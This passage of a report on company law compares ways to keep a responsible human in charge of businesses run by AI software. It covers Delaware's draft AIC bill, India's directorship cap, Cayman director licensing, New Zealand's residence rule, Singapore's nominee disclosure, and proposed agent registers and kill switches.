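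Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that if AI becomes self-aware, the law could make it a legal person, which could then be a director, an officer or even an owner. An AI with its own property could pay damages itself. Nobody has shown that self-aware AI exists, so his argument offers little help with the software that businesses use now.

The most famous "AI director" is VITAL, a program that analysed biotechnology companies. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had given VITAL a board seat. Hong Kong law didn't recognise a program as a director, so VITAL was at most an observer whose analysis the firm promised to consider before investing. The firm's human directors remained responsible for its decisions.

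### How the designs compare with a human director

The table compares the designs on the four purposes a human director might serve, assuming each owner does no more than the rules require.

| Design | Find | Punish | Understand | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human director, as in the UK | The director | The director | A duty, but no test | Only if the others don't outvote or replace her |
| Delaware's AIC | A contact and a representative | Mainly the company and its member | A plan, checked once | The member and the state |
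| A-corp | The human owner | The company, and perhaps the owner | Nobody in particular | A court, and probably the owner |
| AI directors alongside humans | The human directors | The human directors | The human directors, with help | The human directors, if they have a majority |

The AIC is the best option for stopping the software and compensating victims. Someone poisoned by the bakery would rather claim against a company that must hold $50,000 in cash than against Tom, who has £3,000. Requiring a human director is better for punishment, because an AIC's contact does nothing wrong by ignoring the business. A human who used an AIC to commit fraud could still be prosecuted, but investigators would have to find him first, and the contact might not know who he was.

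None of the designs guarantees that a human understands the business. Delaware comes closest to testing for this understanding, because the committee examines the applicant's knowledge before approving the trial. But the applicant is an entity, its experts can leave after the approval, and the member can retrain the agent without the committee's approval. Mixed boards probably offer the best chance of having a human who understands the business, as long as the human directors don't adopt whatever the AI recommends.

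Delaware could improve its bill without adding a board. The member representative already has to be a human whom the courts can reach, so the drafters could also require him to hold the switch and test it regularly, and hold him responsible for failing to use it. Before accepting the post, a careful person would then want to know what the agent was doing, and the committee could ask him about it.

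## Which added rules make a required human more than a signature?

Several governments still require a human director but have added conditions. They limit how many boards one person can join, license directors, require them to live in the country, or make them name whoever instructs them. These rules make straw directors harder to supply and easier to find, but they don't ensure that directors read the company's accounts. Rules aimed at software could go further, though few are law.

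### A limit of twenty companies

India's Companies Act 2013 bars anyone from being a director of more than 20 companies at once, of which no more than ten can be public. The section, which appears in full in the Income Tax Department's *Number of directorships*, doesn't count dormant companies toward the 20. A director who exceeds either limit faces a penalty of 2,000 rupees a day, up to 200,000 rupees (roughly $2,000). The penalty under this section therefore stops growing after about 100 days, even if the director keeps every seat.

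The limit was meant to keep directors from neglecting their duties. An expert committee had earlier proposed a limit of 15 seats in the Ministry of Corporate Affairs' *Management and Board Governance*. It wanted to count seats held as an alternate (a stand-in for an absent director), because someone who stood in on many boards might not do the work properly.

The cap mainly helps directors understand their companies, because it leaves a full-time director about 100 hours a year for each one. It also makes large-scale fronting harder, because a million companies would need at least 50,000 directors, instead of the 250 who would be enough if each could hold 4,000 seats. India can check the limit by computer, since every director has an identification number. The ministry has used its records this way for another rule, and NDTV reported in 2017 that the ministry had flagged 319,637 directors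 as disqualified.

But Tom could join 20 boards without exceeding the cap and ignore all of them. Suppliers of straw directors can get around the cap by recruiting more people, and Indian investigators have found some who did. In 2022 India's Serious Fraud Investigation Office arrested a man named Dortse, whom it accused of setting up shell companies. According to Asia Financial, the office alleged that he had used the names of people who had no education and worked in menial jobs. The Tribune reported that officials had seized the digital signatures of dummy directors, so some of these people may not even have signed for themselves. Nobody seems to have measured whether the cap has made other directors more attentive.

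A cap will mainly affect corporate groups and hardly touch small firms. The British group with 81 subsidiaries would need at least five people to fill one seat on each board. The number of companies a person directs is also a poor measure of their workload. A chain of forty shops counts as one company if a single company owns it, so an owner like Quayside could put all its businesses into one company and need only one director.

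India may tighten the rule. A bill introduced in March 2026 would let the government set a lower limit for particular classes of companies or directors, according to JSA's *Proposed amendments to the Companies Act, 2013* (2026). The government could in principle use that power for companies run by software. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee in September.

### A licence for professional directors

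The Cayman Islands license busy directors instead of banning them. Their 2014 law followed years of publicity about fund directors with hundreds of board seats. According to Mondaq's *CIMA requires the registration or licensing of certain types of directors*, one purpose of the law was to help the local regulator answer requests from regulators abroad.

The Cayman Islands Monetary Authority's *Director Registration and Licensing Bill FAQs* (2017) sets out two levels of checking. A person with up to 19 board seats only has to register, which normally takes 48 hours and involves questions about fraud convictions and disciplinary action. A person with 20 or more needs a licence as a professional director, which takes about four weeks and requires three references (including one from a bank), a police certificate and liability insurance. A company that serves as a director needs a licence even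 for one seat, unless it already holds certain other financial licences.

A professional director in the Cayman Islands pays $3,659 a year for a licence, according to Mondaq's *The Cayman Islands Director Registration and Licensing Act*. That is a small expense for someone who earns at least $5,000 from each of twenty funds, but a nominee who charges $90 per company would need 41 companies just to cover it. If a country combined this fee with India's cap of twenty companies per director, nominees would have to charge at least $183 per company to break even. Quayside could easily afford that, so the fee would discourage casual sellers more than determined buyers.

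The licence helps with finding and punishing directors, and the vetting should keep out people with a record of fraud. The licence does less to ensure that directors understand their role. The law refers to a director's "capacity", but the regulator had not yet explained how it would assess this when it wrote its FAQ. Members of the public can check that a director has a licence, but the search doesn't show how many boards the director sits on.

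Tom has no criminal record, so he could register within two days. But he wouldn't need to register to run a bakery, because the law covers only regulated mutual funds and some securities businesses.

The penalties range from late fees to imprisonment, but the regulator has had trouble getting directors to meet deadlines and pay fees. Some directors missed the first deadline in September 2014 and were given until the end of November, according to the Cayman Islands Monetary Authority's *Directors Registration and Licensing Law 2014* (2017). Maples Group's *Cayman Islands Director Registration* (2025) describes a month-long amnesty in 2025 for registered directors who owed more than two years of fees. None of this shows whether licensed directors do better work. The large study of hedge fund boards by Clifford and colleagues doesn't either, because its filings end in 2013, just before the law.

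### A director who lives in the country

New Zealand's rule was a response to the case of SP Trading, the company that hired the plane carrying North Korean weapons. MBIE's *New Zealand company registration process* cites the case as evidence that people overseas were misusing the country's companies. The government first planned to require either a resident director or a local agent, according to RNZ's *Company registration rules to be tightened* (2010).

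The commerce minister later dropped the idea of requiring a local agent. The Office of the Minister of Commerce's *Misuse of New Zealand Companies and Limited Partnerships*, a paper for the cabinet, points out that many criminals already used local agents, who had no obligation to learn much about the company. It would be in an agent's interests "to know less rather than more". The same objection applies to the contact and the representative in Delaware's draft bill. The minister preferred a resident director because the police would then have a criminally liable person within reach.

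The paper also reports that police had received requests for help concerning 248 companies since 2010, more than eight a month, up from fewer than three a month in the previous four years. About 4,200 of the country's 550,000 companies had no director in New Zealand or Australia, and the registrar considered 1,200 of those high risk.

Parliament passed a rule in 2014 that requires every company to have a director who lives in New Zealand, or one who lives in Australia and is also a director of an Australian company. The New Zealand Law Society's *Registrar of Companies looks at Companies Register changes* reports that the registrar removed 2,433 companies in December 2015 because they had no such director. That is more than half the number the minister had expected the rule to affect, so the rule clearly changed the register. The removals are much weaker evidence of an effect on crime, because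 the owners could have hired a local director or registered a company elsewhere. In March 2022, the government was still promising a new law against criminals who hide behind businesses, according to Scoop's *Govt Cracks Down On Misuse Of NZ Companies*.

The rule might not even have stopped SP Trading. Its only director, Lu Zhang, had worked in Auckland, so she would apparently have met the residence test, but she couldn't tell anyone who had ordered the weapons.

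In his paper, the minister predicted that some people would get around the rule by using resident directors who act as a "proxy" and sign away their daily powers to somebody overseas. He accepted that these directors would be less useful to investigators, but described them as a cheaper way for foreign owners to comply. The average director's fee was NZ$33,000 a year, and even a very small company might pay a few thousand dollars, so honest foreign owners also had a reason to want a proxy. Later, interest.co.nz came across a questionable Australian nominee who gave clients a "backdoor" into New Zealand companies.

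India has both a residence rule and a cap, and straw directors have appeared there too. A disciplinary case at India's institute of chartered accountants, ICAI (2026), cites a tax investigation of 63 Chinese companies in 2021. The investigators found Chinese nationals running Indian shell companies with the help of "dummy resident Directors".

Checking residence also takes work. New Zealand's law doesn't define "lives in", and at least one person challenged the registrar's reading of the phrase. The Companies Office's *Who can be a director* now advises that spending more than 183 days in the country within 12 months is usually enough.

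### Naming whoever gives the instructions

A residence rule can create demand for nominees, because a foreign owner with no local colleagues has to hire a resident to be director. Singapore requires a resident director and has long had firms that supply one. In 2023 its police broke up a money-laundering ring and seized or froze assets worth more than S$3 billion. In 2024 Parliament passed two laws on company services and nominees, which took effect in June 2025.

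Under the Corporate Service Providers Act 2024, nobody may work as a nominee director by way of business unless a registered firm arranges the appointment. The firm must first satisfy itself that the nominee is fit and proper. A firm that breaches its anti-money-laundering duties can face a fine of up to S$100,000. A second law makes companies tell the registrar which directors are nominees and who nominated them. The public can see that a director is a nominee, but only the authorities can see the nominator's name. A company that doesn't keep the required records can face a fine of up to S$25,000.

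Singapore's approach fits the Financial Action Task Force's revised standard, which lets countries choose among requiring nominees to disclose their status and their nominator, licensing nominees, and banning them.

These rules help find people. They also partly distinguish Ana from Tom on paper, because Singapore's definition of a nominee depends on whether a director is accustomed or obliged to follow somebody's instructions. Ana could argue that she isn't, since she makes up her own mind. Tom would have to declare himself a nominee, but once he had named Quayside, the disclosure rule would let him keep obeying it. A supplier who checked the register would at least have a warning.

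The firm that vets the nominee also earns money from the appointment, which weakens the vetting. Many of the firms that Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested skipped their identity checks. Singapore's fines should make firms more careful, but a careful firm might still approve Tom, who is honest and has never been bankrupt. The laws are also too recent for there to be good evidence of their effect. Honest owners pay for the checks through higher fees, which affect a small foreign firm more than a group that can send an employee to live in Singapore.

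### Rules aimed at software

All of these rules assume that a human or a company gives the orders. Lawmakers could add rules for companies in which software makes the decisions, and parts of those rules already exist.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing that software directs the company | A possibility; Blycha and colleagues propose a register of AI agents | Find |
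| A power to halt the software that the owner can't remove | A possibility | Stop |
| A test of competence | Law for India's independent directors, but not about software | Understand |
| Compulsory insurance | Law for licensed Cayman directors, but not about software | Punish, by making money available |
| Minimum capital | A proposal in Delaware's draft bill | Punish, by making money available |

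Blycha and colleagues would register each AI system and tie it to one or more identified legal persons. A flour supplier dealing with the bakery's agent could then find out who is responsible for it. But a legal person can be a company, so the register might lead only to Quayside. Directors could also be required to disclose the software's role, but Tom receives emails from the shareholder and doesn't know what writes them, so he could honestly declare that no software directs the bakery. The duty would have to fall on Quayside as well.

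The filing requirement would also need a threshold, because nearly every business uses software to make some decisions. If a bakery had to file a form because a program reorders its flour, the register would fill with useless entries. The rule might instead cover only programs that can make payments or sign contracts above a certain amount without human approval.

A power to halt the software would help Ana most. Blycha and colleagues describe the ability to revoke an agent's authority as a "legal kill switch". For Ana to control it, the bank would have to freeze the software's payments on her instruction alone, and Quayside would have to be barred from dismissing her until somebody independent had looked at her reasons. Nobody seems to have proposed that whole arrangement. India's bill has a weaker version for independent directors. A former secretary of the accountants' institute told Business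 Standard (*Wanted, a fit and proper director*, 2026) that the bill would help stop companies from suppressing a director's serious concerns when she leaves.

Tom could hold the same power for years without using it, or give Quayside his password. The law could make him test the switch every few months, which would show that it works but not that he knows when to press it. A director could also use the power against honest owners by threatening to stop all payments in a quarrel over her fee, and staff might miss their wages while a court settled the dispute. A short freeze that ends unless a judge extends it would limit the damage.

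Competence is easier to test. India has required independent directors to pass an exam since 2019, with exceptions for experienced accountants, lawyers and some other professionals, and it added a course on reading financial statements in 2024. A similar exam could test whether a director can read an agent's records, set its spending limits and shut it down. This would probably help Ana, since expertise seems to reduce automation bias. But Tom could pass the exam and still ignore the bakery, just as directors with accounting experience signed blank cheques in *Dorchester Finance*.

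India's bill would go further by requiring directors to be "fit and proper", with different criteria for different classes of companies. Business Standard reports that many of those consulted feared that people could misuse the test to remove a director. Ana faces that risk, because her company's owner would welcome a respectable reason to get rid of her. The parliamentary committee also objected that the bill leaves the criteria to the ministry, when something so important belongs in the act itself. An exam for every director would be a nuisance for someone who owns and runs a single shop, so it makes more sense to require one only where software has wide powers.

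Insurance and capital requirements don't depend on the director's character. In a non-binding 2020 resolution, the European Parliament asked for compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it might check whether anyone really supervises the software, but a rule that merely requires a policy doesn't guarantee that check. The Cayman regulator accepts cover from the funds themselves or from a group plan, so a director can comply without an insurer examining how he works. Blycha and colleagues warn that making businesses strictly liable for their agents, without a practical way to manage and insure the risk, would discourage businesses from using agents at all.

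A minimum capital requirement of $50,000, the figure used earlier to illustrate Delaware's bill, would mean little to Harbour Foods but could stop someone from opening her first shop. The money would help the bakery's victims whether or not Tom was paying attention, so it would give him no incentive to pay attention.

### Would companies just register somewhere else?

LoPucki thinks competition between governments would defeat rules like these. Governments earn money by registering companies, companies would rather avoid regulation, and a company can choose where to register and move later. He expects a race "to no meaningful regulation at all". If the UK required a licensed director with a kill switch, Quayside could run its bakery through a company registered in a country that didn't.

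New Zealand offers some support for this. The minister's paper says that easy registration "should remain a competitive advantage", and it acknowledges that foreign owners could avoid the residence rule by operating in New Zealand through a company formed in their home country. Sharman, who had set up companies in New Zealand and Australia for his research, told interest.co.nz that criminals would now probably find Australia easier.

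However, the same paper shows that a lax register can harm a country. The European Union removed New Zealand from its banking and corporate "white list" in 2011. The minister cited this in arguing for tighter rules, although the EU was mainly concerned about money-laundering controls.

A country can also attach its conditions to doing business there, so that it matters less where a company is registered. The Cayman law partly does this, because it applies to the directors of regulated funds wherever they live. The UK could require any company, British or foreign, to name a human with the power to stop its payments before it opens a bank account, hires staff or sells food. Quayside can change the bakery's country of registration in an afternoon, but the rule would still apply because the bakery operates in the UK. Blycha and colleagues suggest a similar rule for software agents, which would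 have to register before taking part in the economy. Businesses would admit only registered agents to their systems.

This would work best for businesses with premises, employees or a licence to lose. An online business that takes payment in cryptocurrency may not need a bank or a shop, and a criminal one, the kind that worried LoPucki most, wouldn't apply for permission. Honest foreign companies would face a second set of rules and might have to appoint an extra person in every country where they trade. The UK would also often have to take a foreign company's word for who controls it because, as LoPucki points out, governments mostly can't tell who controls even the companies they register themselves.
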